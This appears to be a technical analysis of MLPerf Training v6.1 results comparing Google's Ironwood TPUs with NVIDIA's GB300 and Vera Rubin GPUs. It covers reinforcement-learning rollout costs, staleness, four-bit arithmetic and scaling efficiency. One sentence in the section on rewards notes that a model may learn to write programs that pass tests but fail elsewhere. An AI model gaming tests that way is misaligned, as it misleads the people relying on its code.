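Ironwood's memory speed sets a rough limit on how fast each attempt can grow. Four chips could just hold the 794 gigabytes of parameters, but they would have almost no room left for the attempts themselves, so this estimate assumes that a copy of the model occupies eight chips, which can together read 58.4 terabytes per second. When many attempts are in progress, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read nearly all the parameters to add one token to each attempt. That takes about 14 milliseconds, which limits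 each attempt to at most 74 tokens per second. An attempt of 8,192 tokens would take nearly two minutes, even if the network and the tools caused no delay.

At that speed, each copy could complete fewer than ten such attempts in a row in 18 minutes. More copies would let the system generate more attempts at once, but no single attempt would finish sooner. Storing one byte per parameter would speed up each attempt. Dividing each copy among more chips would too, though more chips would then have to exchange data for every token. This is probably why the entries on this test are much smaller than those on DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA's fastest entry, at 10.44 minutes, used 1,024 GPUs.

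Attempts also vary in length. According to AMD's guide to verl, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, most attempts in a batch finish quickly but a few run very long, and the training chips sit idle until the last one is done. Suppose eight equal groups of chips each work on one attempt. Seven attempts take one minute and one takes four. If no group starts new work until the slowest finishes, the chips are busy for 11 of the 32 group-minutes, or 34% of the time.

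GRPO makes this worse because it needs the whole group's rewards to calculate the mean, so one slow attempt holds up the other seven at the same task.

The system also has to run the code that the model writes. It does this on ordinary processors in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that keep faulty or harmful code away from the rest of the system. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, 2026) compared ways to provide sandboxes and found that the slowest took up to 110 times as long as the fastest to start from cold. The projected worker-hours for a million attempts of 150 steps each differed by only a factor of 1.8, probably because a sandbox starts once and then serves many steps.

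Even a delay of a tenth of a second per step would add about 4,200 worker-hours over a million attempts of 150 steps each. Graviet concludes that engineers should treat the sandboxes as part of the training system. MLPerf in effect does so, because its measured time includes running the code. A time on this test therefore depends partly on processors and software separate from the accelerators.

After each update, the generating chips need the new parameters. If a copy of the model occupies eight Ironwood chips, each chip has to receive about 99 gigabytes, which takes less than a tenth of a second at the full speed of its links. Over a network a hundredth as fast, the transfer would take about eight seconds. The software also has to rearrange the parameters, because the best way to divide a model among chips is usually different for training and generation.

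A subtler problem is that the generation and training programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters, because they round numbers or order calculations differently. In a mixture of experts, a tiny difference can make the router choose another expert, which makes the difference larger. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a system for large-scale reinforcement learning on TPUs, lists numerical agreement between generation and training as one of its four main challenges.

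Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* describes one remedy, truncated importance sampling. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's probability in the training software to its probability in the generating software, capped at 2 by default. If the training software gives a token a probability of 30% and the generating software gave it 10%, the ratio is 3, so the trainer uses 2. Without the cap, a few tokens with very large ratios could dominate an update.

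### Google's 18.02 minutes

格隆汇 reports that Google's 640 Ironwood chips generated code and trained the model on it at the same time during the 18.02-minute run, and that the training chips spent less than 3% of their time waiting. The run used about 192 chip-hours, compared with 232 for the 1.70-minute pretraining run.

The report refers separately to "training chips", so Google probably ran generation and learning on different groups of chips. The 640 chips could have been split into 512 and 128, though other splits are equally possible. Generation probably had the larger group, because models generate text slowly.

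To see what overlap can save, suppose generating enough attempts for one update takes 40 seconds of work from all 640 chips, but the longest attempt takes 70 seconds. Learning from the attempts takes all the chips another 20 seconds. If the system alternates between the two jobs, each update takes 70 + 20 = 90 seconds.

If 427 chips only generate while the other 213 only learn, generation takes 40 × 640 ÷ 427, or about 60 seconds per update, and learning takes 20 × 640 ÷ 213, also about 60 seconds. A generating chip that finishes early starts another attempt, and the long attempt joins a later update. The same 640 chips then complete an update about every 60 seconds instead of every 90.

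The saving comes entirely from reducing idle time. If every attempt had taken 40 seconds, the alternating system would also have needed 60 seconds, and separating the jobs would have saved no time. Overlap is most useful when attempts vary widely in length, as they do in coding. AMD also expects the gains to grow with the size of the system.

The number of generating chips has to suit the number of training chips. The training chips run out of attempts if there are too few generating chips, and attempts pile up and grow old if there are too many. Google's figure of less than 3%, or about half a minute over the whole run, rules out a serious shortage of attempts. That is a good result, since a few slow attempts can stall the whole workload.

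But the figure covers only the training chips. If there were 128 of them, it covers a fifth of the system, and the other 512 chips could have waited much longer without changing the figure. A company can keep its training chips busy by adding more generating chips than it needs. A lack of waiting also doesn't show that the training chips worked efficiently, since slower training chips would have waited even less.

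### The cost of learning from older attempts

While some chips generate an attempt, the training chips keep updating the model. If an attempt takes two minutes and the trainer completes an update every 30 seconds, the model has changed four times by the end. The model is then trained on an attempt that its current version might not have made, which engineers call staleness.

*RLAX* supports both on-policy and off-policy training by tracking model versions. In on-policy training, every attempt comes from the latest version, while off-policy training also accepts attempts from earlier versions. An on-policy system can start training on finished attempts while slower ones continue, but it has to wait for the last attempt before it completes the update. Waiting was below 3%, so Google's training chips almost certainly used some older attempts.

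Staleness makes GRPO less effective in two ways. As the model changes, more tokens reach the edge of the clipping range and stop contributing to the update. The advantages also become outdated. Suppose the model passed two of eight attempts at a task when it generated the group but would now pass six. The old group gives each pass an advantage of +1.73, but a new group would give it only +0.58. The trainer therefore strongly reinforces behavior that the model has already mostly learned.

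Chen and colleagues consider some staleness tolerable but too much harmful. They also discuss updating the parameters during an attempt, so that a newer model generates the later part of a long attempt. This reduces staleness, but one attempt may then contain tokens from several versions of the model. The software has to record each token's probability when the model generates it, or the trainer can't correctly calculate the ratio used for clipping.

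In the example with 60-second and 90-second updates, the overlapping system would finish first unless it needed at least 50% more updates. If staleness raised the number of updates by 20%, the overlapping system would still take only 80% as long as the other system.

Extra updates make a run take longer to reach the target, so Google's time of 18.02 minutes already includes any slowdown in learning caused by overlap. To measure that effect separately, Google would have to rerun the test on the same chips without overlap and compare the number of updates.

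### Longer tasks, other rewards and better agents

Many tasks that companies want agents to do take much longer than the attempts in this test probably do. Surge AI, which trained a smaller Qwen3.5 model to use office tools, describes tasks that generally need at least 25 to 40 turns and between 80,000 and 100,000 tokens. A single attempt would take almost 23 minutes if the model had to write 100,000 tokens at 74 per second, which is longer than Google's whole run. Some of those tokens would be tool output, which a model reads much faster than it writes, and Google's system may have generated text faster than 74 tokens per second. Even so, an 18-minute run leaves little time for repeated attempts of that length.

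Longer attempts would change which system does best. Each attempt would need more memory and give sandboxes and tools more chances to cause delays. Staleness would also get worse, since the model would change more times before an attempt ended. Mercor (2026), a company that sells training data and evaluations, says researchers have published less about agents for office work than about coding agents partly because long attempts and realistic environments are expensive.

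Calculating the reward from tests of program code also takes unusually little computation. Paper Instruments points out that most professional work has no such test. Assessing a legal chronology or an investment memo can take judgment, so the company designs the reward for each task separately. If another language model judges the work, the system also needs chips for that model, and the trainer may have to wait for grades instead of attempts.

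Rewards that give partial credit would also affect GRPO. Surge AI's graders check each requirement of a task separately, so an attempt might meet eight requirements out of ten. Surge AI notes that this leaves more tasks with a usable signal, because eight attempts that all fail to finish a task may still get different scores. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. If four attempts score 0.50 and the other four score 0.52, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had passed, so the model learns from noise when the difference comes only from inconsistent grading.

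Every successful entrant stops at the same accuracy, so a model that reaches it in ten minutes should be about as good at the benchmark's tasks as one that takes an hour. The target also covers only one kind of work, and passing tests is an imperfect sign of good code. A model might learn to write programs that pass the tests but are hard to maintain or fail on other inputs.

Mercor trained the same model, Qwen3.5 397B, for longer with reinforcement learning, raising its first-try success rate on office tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. That is a relative gain of about 70%, but the trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the time.

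MLCommons has a separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, for systems that run finished agents. It uses coding and business tasks and, according to Koparkar, checks that the agents still complete them correctly. Its models include Kimi K3, a large open model built for agentic work, so a good score is not evidence about the agents that an MLPerf Training run produces.

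## The runs on NVIDIA GPUs by Google Cloud, NVIDIA and Microsoft

Google entered the reinforcement learning test more often on NVIDIA's GPUs than on its own chips. Six of its ten results used NVIDIA GPUs, five of them on this test, according to IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the sixth, 256 GB300 GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 31.96 minutes. IT之家 also confirms that the 1.70-minute Ironwood run trained DeepSeek-V3.

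| Benchmark | Results on Ironwood | Results on NVIDIA GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | 1 | 5 |
| The other five tests | 0 | 0 |

All ten results come from two of the seven tests. Google submitted no results for image generation, recommendation or the smaller language models on either kind of chip.

Google rents out GB200 systems as A4X and the newer GB300 systems as A4X Max. It used both in its reinforcement learning entries, but IT之家 gives no times or GPU counts for those entries.

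Google has a commercial reason to submit results on NVIDIA GPUs, because it rents them to customers alongside its own chips. Many AI companies have software written for NVIDIA's chips, and moving it to TPUs takes work. In *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*, 卜 describes software as the main obstacle to wider use of TPUs outside Google. Many developers write models in PyTorch, and Google's earlier tool translated their code into JAX, which made it hard to tune. Google has been building a replacement, TorchTPU, that runs PyTorch directly on TPUs.

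Customers can also rent GB300s from Google's competitors. The GPUs are the same everywhere, so cloud companies compete on price, networks, software and reliability. They can use MLPerf entries to show that their clouds run the GPUs at full speed.

Google's DeepSeek-V3 run on 256 GPUs used 136 chip-hours (256 × 31.96 minutes ÷ 60), while the 1,024-GPU run that NVIDIA chose as its GB300 baseline used 137. A smaller system should need slightly fewer chip-hours because it loses less time to communication, but Google's result is still within a few percent of what would be expected from a well-tuned system.

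### The NVL72 rack and the network between racks

The GB200 and GB300 GPUs in these runs sit in NVL72 racks. Each rack has 36 Grace processors and 72 Blackwell GPUs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. The GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic of training, while the Grace processors prepare data and send instructions to the GPUs.

Each GPU in the rack can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink while receiving at the same rate, which NVIDIA advertises as a combined 1.8 terabytes per second. The links run to a set of switches, so a message between any two GPUs in the rack crosses only one switch. A message between two TPUs on Ironwood's torus may have to cross many links.

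Traffic between racks is much slower. For its first GB300 entry in November 2025, NVIDIA used links of 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, a ninth of the NVLink speed. These links can use InfiniBand, a type of network developed for supercomputers, or a version of the Ethernet found in ordinary data centers. Either can support a very large run, and CoreWeave used Ethernet for its 8,192-GPU record in June.

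Because of this difference in speed, engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. In a mixture-of-experts model, that is usually the all-to-all exchange. Each 64-GPU group in MLCommons' reference implementation fits in one 72-GPU rack.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. On 10,240 GPUs, the minimum batch gives each GPU 6,144 tokens per step. Using the same round figures as for Ironwood, each token causes about 13 megabytes of traffic, so each GPU sends about 83 gigabytes per step. That takes 0.09 seconds over NVLink but 0.83 seconds between racks. If NVIDIA's 10,240-GPU run took about 50 steps, each step lasted about 1.7 seconds, and an exchange between racks would have taken about half of that time.

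Gradients still have to travel between racks. If each group of 64 GPUs held the whole model, each GPU would have 21 gigabytes of gradients and would send about twice that amount to average them. This would take 0.42 seconds, or a quarter of the step. Pipeline parallelism shortens the transfer by giving each rack only some of the layers. With eight stages, each GPU holds an eighth as many parameters and needs about 0.05 seconds, although the pipeline adds idle time.

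The sizes of the runs suggest that NVIDIA often leaves part of each rack unused. Both 1,024 and 10,240 are multiples of 64 but not of 72, the number of GPUs in a rack. If the largest run used 64 GPUs per rack, it occupied 160 racks containing 11,520 GPUs. The other 1,280 GPUs could have served as spares.

### Training with four-bit numbers

In the November 2025 round, NVIDIA became the first company to submit MLPerf Training results using four-bit arithmetic. It used its own format, NVFP4, for every language model in the suite.

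Four bits can form only 16 patterns. In NVFP4, they stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same values with a minus sign. These would be useless on their own, since a model's parameters are often around 0.01 and would all round to zero. NVFP4 therefore divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and stores a scale factor for each block in eight bits. To recover a number, the chip multiplies the four-bit value by the block's scale factor. (A further scale factor for the whole table of numbers keeps the block factors within range.)

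Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. The largest four-bit value is 6, so the scale factor is 0.03 ÷ 6 = 0.005. Four of the block's numbers might then come out as follows:

| Original number | Divided by 0.005 | Nearest four-bit value | Recovered number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 | 6 | 6 | 0.030 |
| 0.012 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.010 |
| −0.004 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these errors are large, but each result in a neural network is the sum of thousands of products, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

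A single unusually large number causes larger rounding errors. If the block also contained 1.2, the scale factor would have to rise to 0.2, and all four numbers in the table would round to zero. With blocks of 16, an outlier can affect only the other 15 numbers in its block.

MXFP4, an industry-standard format, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors, so its scaling is coarser than NVFP4's. NVIDIA's own researchers report in a paper that NVFP4 reaches the same accuracy as MXFP4 with significantly fewer training tokens. MXFP4 is still good enough for MLPerf, since AMD (2026) used it for both of its language model tests in June.

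Each NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the scale factor (16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits for 16 numbers). This is a little over half the size of an eight-bit number, so the chip can read and move the data almost twice as fast. Circuits for multiplying four-bit numbers are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. According to NVIDIA, the peak four-bit speed of Blackwell GPUs is twice their eight-bit speed. For Blackwell Ultra, the version in GB300 systems, it is three times the eight-bit speed.

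Training speeds up by less than a factor of three because only the large matrix multiplications use four bits. Suppose these take 60% of a training step in eight-bit arithmetic (an invented figure). If they run three times as fast, they take 20% of the original step time. The other 40% stays the same, so the step takes 60% as long and training is about 1.7 times as fast.

The software also keeps a high-precision copy of the parameters, which it updates and then converts to four bits for the multiplications. In the example block, the four-bit values on either side of 0.010 are 0.0075 and 0.015. A training step might change the parameter by 0.00001, and rounding to four bits would erase that change every time.

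Rounding can also be random. If a gradient is 2.4 and the nearest permitted values are 2 and 3, the software can round up to 3 with 40% probability and down to 2 with 60% probability. The rounded values then average 2.4 over many steps, whereas always rounding to the nearest value could push the model slightly in the same wrong direction each time.

Even with these methods, NVIDIA switched from four-bit to eight-bit numbers for the last few steps of its November 2025 runs to recover accuracy, a technique it calls "healing". For Llama 3.1 8B, it also used eight bits in the attention calculations, where its earlier entries had used 16. That change made training 5% faster.

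All three of CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 entries in June, including the record, used an eight-bit format, MXFP8, so fast times on this test don't necessarily depend on four-bit arithmetic. If the v6.1 runs also used eight bits, the four-bit format NVFP4 contributed nothing to NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 times. On tests where four-bit arithmetic works, NVIDIA has an advantage over Google because Ironwood, as 卜 notes, has no native support for it.

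### Two runs on 10,240 GPUs

NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 on 10,240 GB300 GPUs in 1.38 minutes, a time that IT之家 takes from the company's technical account. It was the fastest result on this test, and no system in the round was larger. Koparkar reports that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, used the same number of GPUs in older GB200 systems, but gives no time for that run.

Azure's run must have taken longer than 1.38 minutes if it was on the same test, as Koparkar's account implies. In June, 8,192 GB200s took 1.65 times as long as 8,192 GB300s on DeepSeek-V3. At the same ratio, Azure's run would have taken about 2.3 minutes, but better software could have made it much shorter.

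GB300's peak speed in four-bit arithmetic is 50% higher than GB200's. According to NVIDIA, it is also twice as fast at softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into proportions, which makes the attention part of a model up to 1.3 times as fast. GB300 also has 50% more memory, so on Llama 2 70B LoRA, NVIDIA could fit the whole model on one GPU and avoid the communication between GPUs that splitting it would require.

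The DeepSeek-V3 times on NVIDIA hardware in v6.1 show how much efficiency the largest run gave up:

| GPU | Number of GPUs | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 (Google Cloud) | 256 | 31.96 | 136 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| GB300 (NVIDIA) | 10,240 | 1.38 | 236 |
| Vera Rubin | 256 | about 16 | about 68 |
| Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |

The run on 10,240 GB300s finished 5.8 times as fast as the run on 1,024 (8.03 ÷ 1.38), a scaling efficiency of 58%. It therefore used 72% more chip-hours to produce a model of the same quality.

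The formula *a* + *b* ÷ *N* roughly described the June times. Fitting it to the new runs on 1,024 and 10,240 GPUs gives a fixed time *a* of 0.64 minutes, the same as in June. A formula with two unknowns will fit two points exactly, so Google's run on 256 GPUs is a better test. The formula predicts 30.2 minutes for that run, which took 31.96 minutes, 6% longer and not far outside the noise.

If the fixed time is about 0.64 minutes, it made up nearly half of the 1.38-minute run, and doubling the system to 20,480 GPUs would save only about 22 seconds. The fixed time takes up such a large share partly because the benchmark involves so little work. A real pretraining run lasts for weeks, so one-off delays matter far less, but any delay that recurs in every step would slow it just as much.

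### Vera Rubin's first results

Vera Rubin entered MLPerf Training for the first time in v6.1. Its NVL72 rack still has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA gives its NVLink speed as 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, twice that of GB300. Vera Rubin also uses a newer type of memory, HBM4, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026).

On DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s took 8.03, a ratio of 1.94 that NVIDIA rounds to "2x". Both runs were in the closed division and the gap is far too large to be noise, so this is strong evidence that Vera Rubin is faster. On 256 GPUs, Google's GB300 run took 31.96 minutes, about twice the 16 minutes that Koparkar gives for Vera Rubin, which suggests that NVIDIA did not pick a slow baseline.

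The gains on the other six tests were smaller. NVIDIA lists them as follows, each for systems with equal numbers of GPUs:

| Benchmark | GPUs in each system | Vera Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6× |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | 128 | 1.4× |

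A typical gain was therefore about 1.5 times, and the headline "up to 2x" applies only to the best of the seven. The other six are too close to rank reliably, because a 5% error in either time could turn 1.5 into 1.6.

Faster links might explain why DeepSeek-V3 gained the most. It has a demanding all-to-all exchange, and its comparison is the only one in the table on more than 128 GPUs. But gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3.5 397B are also mixtures of experts, and they gained no more than the dense models did. Both ran on only 64 GPUs, so DeepSeek-V3 may have gained more because of its traffic between racks. Software tuning is another possible cause, since companies have reason to spend the most effort on DeepSeek-V3, the suite's largest pretraining test.

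The reinforcement learning test includes work that a faster GPU can't speed up, such as running the model's code on ordinary processors. If all the GPU work became twice as fast but the whole run only 1.4 times as fast, other work would have to take up about 43% of the GB300 system's time (43% + 57% ÷ 2 = 71.5% of the original time, and 1 ÷ 0.715 ≈ 1.4). That share seems high, so the GPU work probably gained less than it did on DeepSeek-V3.

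Vera Rubin's fastest time on this test was 10.44 minutes, on 1,024 GPUs. According to IT之家, the target is 69% accuracy on the coding tasks, and Google's Ironwood run reached 76.5%. One likely reason for the overshoot is that systems check the accuracy only at intervals. A run that passes 69% just after one check has to continue until the next, so all times on this test depend partly on chance.

### How well Vera Rubin scales

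Koparkar reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 training time from 16 minutes to about four. The larger system's exact time was 4.14 minutes, so it was 16 ÷ 4.14 = 3.86 times as fast with four times as many GPUs. That is a scaling efficiency of 3.86 ÷ 4, or 97%.

This efficiency is good, but the estimate is imprecise. If one of the two times were 5% too high and the other 5% too low, the true efficiency could be as low as 88%, or the calculated figure could exceed 100%.

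The AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post attributes the efficiency to Vera Rubin's faster NVLink and new network cards, but GB300 seems to scale about as well from 256 to 1,024 GPUs without them. The speed-up from Google's run on 256 GPUs to the baseline run on 1,024 was 31.96 ÷ 8.03 = 3.98, an efficiency of more than 99%, though different software may have affected the comparison. Vera Rubin may still have needed the faster links, because a chip that computes twice as fast needs its data sooner.

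The 10,240-GPU run had an efficiency of 58%, which shows that communication becomes a serious problem on much larger systems. Koparkar gives no Vera Rubin result above 1,024 GPUs. If Vera Rubin scaled as GB300 did, a run on 10,240 GPUs would take about 0.7 minutes. It could easily take longer, because faster arithmetic makes any fixed delays a larger share of the run.

### Official results, reruns and NVIDIA's claims

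The times and gains above come from official submissions, which other entrants could review. They show what experts can achieve with these machines. In *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks*, Rojas (2026) points out that NVIDIA's engineers and cloud partners tuned the runs closely, so a customer with off-the-shelf software may not see the same gains.

NVIDIA's unverified reruns covered Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and DLRMv4, all on Vera Rubin. The faster times are plausible, because software for a new chip usually has a lot of room to improve, but they don't belong in a ranking with the official times. Comparing them with the official GB300 times would also exaggerate the benefit of the new hardware, since newer software would account for part of the difference.

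NVIDIA claims the fastest time on all seven tests. Its Vera Rubin system was fastest on six, and its GB300 system was fastest on DeepSeek-V3, using ten times as many GPUs as the 4.14-minute Vera Rubin run. The company also says its platform was the only one with results on every test, and Vera Rubin completed all seven by itself. Google's TPUs competed on only two, DeepSeek-V3 and reinforcement learning, so NVIDIA's wins on the other five are not evidence that its chips are faster than Ironwood on those tests.

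## Comparing Google's and NVIDIA's chips across MLPerf rounds

Ironwood and NVIDIA's GPUs ran two of the same tests in v6.1, DeepSeek-V3 and reinforcement learning. Google had not entered a TPU in MLPerf Training since June 2025, so these tests are the first direct comparison of the companies' current chips in this benchmark.

### Google's earlier entries

In the v4.1 round of November 2024, Google entered two generations of TPU. The older one, TPU v5p, trained the language model GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, while the new one, Trillium, trained only GPT-3. XPU.pub was disappointed that 2,048 Trillium chips were only 8% faster than 2,048 v5p chips. Google had advertised Trillium as 4.7 times as fast as the TPU v5e, a chip roughly half as powerful as the v5p, so Trillium should have been more than twice as fast as the v5p.

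Google entered fewer tests in the following rounds. IEEE Spectrum reported that in June 2025 it ran a single test, image generation, on Trillium. By then, MLCommons listed Trillium as an available product rather than a preview. Google entered no TPUs in the next two rounds.

Google also stopped entering TPUs in MLPerf Inference. According to Kim, it entered Trillium in April 2025 but no TPU in the next two rounds, including the April 2026 round, when it could have entered Ironwood. Kim wrote that entering a TPU in the next round would be a good start if Google wanted to win TPU customers.

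| Round | Date | TPUs entered | Tests on TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training v4.1 | November 2024 | TPU v5p, Trillium | GPT-3, Stable Diffusion |
| Inference v5.0 | April 2025 | Trillium | not found |
| Training v5.0 | June 2025 | Trillium | Stable Diffusion |
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | none | |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | none | |
| Inference v6.0 | April 2026 | none | |
| Training v6.0 | June 2026 | none | |
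| Training v6.1 | November 2026 | Ironwood | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5 GRPO |

No MLPerf Training test has results for both Trillium and Ironwood, because MLCommons dropped GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion before Ironwood's first entry. The results therefore can't be used to measure how much faster Ironwood is than its predecessor. Each TPU can still be compared with the NVIDIA GPUs of its time, though this is a rougher check.

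### Chip-minutes and the 2024 comparison

Companies rarely enter systems of the same size, so analysts often compare chip-minutes, the number of chips multiplied by the minutes a run took. If 100 chips finish in 10 minutes, the run uses 1,000 chip-minutes. Fewer chip-minutes for the same job suggest a faster chip.

Blocks and Files' *AI processing speeds continue to improve in MLPerf Training* quotes a per-chip comparison by Karl Freund, an analyst at Cambrian-AI Research. In November 2024, 512 Trillium chips finished in 102 minutes, while 64 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs took just over 193 minutes. Trillium used about 52,200 chip-minutes (512 × 102) and Blackwell about 12,400 (64 × 193), a ratio of 4.2. Freund concluded that Blackwell was over four times as fast per accelerator, but he called such normalizing "always a dangerous and inaccurate math exercise".

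In the same round's Llama 2 fine-tuning test, XPU.pub noted, 1,024 NVIDIA GPUs were less than four times as fast as 64. The larger system had 16 times as many GPUs, so it used more than four times as many chip-minutes. By Freund's method, the smaller system's GPUs would misleadingly appear more than four times as fast as the larger system's, although NVIDIA made both.

System size probably explains much less of Freund's own ratio. The runs he compared took hours rather than minutes, so fixed delays were a small share of the time. XPU.pub also found that Google's training times fell roughly in proportion as chips were added, so a smaller Trillium system would probably have used nearly as many chip-minutes.

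A better objection is that the two companies' chips were different sizes. A Blackwell GPU has two large pieces of silicon, called dies, while Trillium has one compute die. Counting dies instead of chips would cut the ratio from 4.2 to 2.1. The difference matters less for Ironwood, which Google (2025) describes as its first TPU with two compute dies.

XPU.pub wrote that comparing Google's and NVIDIA's accelerators "borders on meaningless", because the companies have different objectives and rarely enter similar systems. But it estimated that NVIDIA's H200, the generation before Blackwell, was twice as fast as the TPU v5p.

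### DeepSeek-V3 in v6.1

Google's largest Ironwood run used 8,192 × 1.70, or about 13,900 chip-minutes. NVIDIA's results on the same test range from far below that to slightly above it:

| Chip | Number of chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| GB300 (Google Cloud) | 256 | 31.96 | 8,200 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| Ironwood | 8,192 | 1.70 | 13,900 |
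| GB300 (NVIDIA) | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,100 |

Ironwood used 1.7 times as many chip-minutes as the 1,024-GPU GB300 system and 3.3 times as many as Vera Rubin. NVIDIA's 10,240-GPU run also used 1.7 times as many chip-minutes as its 1,024-GPU run, even though both used GB300s, so the Ironwood ratio doesn't show that a GB300 is 1.7 times as fast as an Ironwood chip.

CoreWeave's June runs show the same effect. Its total rose from about 11,300 chip-minutes on 2,048 GB300s to about 16,500 on 8,192, so its scaling efficiency was 69%.

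This penalty varies by test. When NVIDIA went from 512 to 5,120 GPUs on Llama 3.1 405B in November 2025, it kept 85% efficiency, compared with 58% for its tenfold increase on DeepSeek-V3. The Llama run still took 10 minutes on the larger system, and the model is dense, so it needs no all-to-all exchange between experts. So no single correction for system size would work for every test.

### Comparing systems of the same size

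A fairer comparison uses the same number of chips. With 8,192 each, Ironwood took 1.70 minutes in November and CoreWeave's GB300s took 2.02 minutes in June, so Ironwood was 19% faster. The difference is more than noise would normally explain, but the runs were five months apart.

NVIDIA's software can improve a lot in that time. In the three months before its June account of v6.0, NVIDIA made GB300s train DeepSeek-V3 1.3 times as fast without changing the hardware. The June time also can't be compared closely with another company's result, since CoreWeave was the only entrant to run this test on more than 2,048 GB300s in that round.

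Comparing rounds also assumes that the rules stayed the same, and small changes in method can matter more than the choice of chip. In June's open division, HPE used a single GB300 rack to train Llama 3.1 405B and cut the time from 475 minutes to 50. HPE said in the MLCommons companion document that it did this by shortening the initial warm-up and using smaller batches.

NVIDIA's v6.1 runs avoid both problems, although none of the known GB300 times is for 8,192 GPUs. The 10,240-GPU time of 1.38 minutes gives an upper limit. If speed fell in proportion to the number of GPUs, an 8,192-GPU run would take 1.38 × 10,240 ÷ 8,192, or 1.73 minutes. The true figure is probably lower, because smaller systems usually waste less time on communication.

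The formula *a* + *b* ÷ *N*, fitted to NVIDIA's runs on 1,024 and 10,240 GPUs, gives about 1.56 minutes. A GB300 system of Ironwood's size would therefore probably have taken between 1.56 and 1.73 minutes, a range that includes Google's 1.70. At worst, Ironwood took about 9% longer, which is too small a difference to say with confidence which chip is faster, given the noise in MLPerf scores.

So the 19% lead over June's GB300 time probably reflects five months of software work rather than the chips themselves. The 1.7-fold deficit in chip-minutes is an equally poor measure of the chips at this scale, where Ironwood and GB300 performed roughly the same.

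### Smaller Ironwood systems

GB300 was probably faster on smaller systems. According to IT之家, Google entered three Ironwood results on DeepSeek-V3 and reported 96% scaling efficiency up to 4,096 chips. IT之家 gives a time only for the largest run, which took 1.70 minutes. Google presumably measured the 96% from its smallest run. If so, we can use the largest run's time to roughly estimate how many chip-minutes the smallest run used.

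The efficiency of the last doubling, from 4,096 to 8,192 chips, is missing. The smallest run used about 12,400 chip-minutes (13,900 × 0.93 × 0.96) if that efficiency was 93%, or about 10,100 if it was 76%, as in CoreWeave's last doubling in June.

Both estimates are well above the 8,200 chip-minutes of the 1,024-GPU GB300 run. They imply that a GB300 was roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as an Ironwood chip on small systems. The gap would shrink a little if Google's smallest system had more than 1,024 chips, because GB300 would also have lost some efficiency at that size. Ironwood would match the 8,200 figure only if the last doubling had been just 62% efficient, which is less efficient than any of the doublings from June.

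If these estimates are right, Ironwood catches up on large systems because it loses less speed as they grow. That would fit the hardware's design, since a superpod avoids the slow links that connect GB300 racks.

An efficiency of 96% is high. Cisco reported 76% to 80% for doubling the number of GPUs in its language-model pretraining runs in June. But high efficiency is easier to achieve with a slower chip. If two systems each wait 0.2 seconds per step for data, the wait takes up 9% of the step when computation takes two seconds and 17% when it takes one. Google's 96% is therefore good evidence that its network suits its chip, but weaker evidence that the network would suit a faster one.

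Vera Rubin is ahead of Ironwood at any plausible scaling efficiency. Its 1,024-GPU run used about 4,200 chip-minutes, while the estimates for Google's smallest Ironwood run are 2.4 to 2.9 times as high. If Vera Rubin kept its twofold lead over GB300 on 8,192 GPUs, it would finish in about 0.8 minutes, less than half Ironwood's time. Software problems at that scale could reduce the lead, but only severe ones would remove it.

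### Reinforcement learning

On the reinforcement learning test, Google's 640 Ironwood chips took 18.02 minutes, or about 11,500 chip-minutes. The 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs took 10.44 minutes, or about 10,700 chip-minutes. Ironwood used 8% more chip-minutes than Vera Rubin, a much smaller gap than on DeepSeek-V3, where it used 3.3 times as many.

This time the size difference favours Ironwood, because Vera Rubin ran on the larger system. If Vera Rubin lost no efficiency between 640 and 1,024 GPUs, 640 of them would take 10,700 ÷ 640, or 16.7 minutes. If that scaling were only 85% efficient (an invented figure), they would take about 14.2 minutes, and Ironwood's run would be 27% longer.

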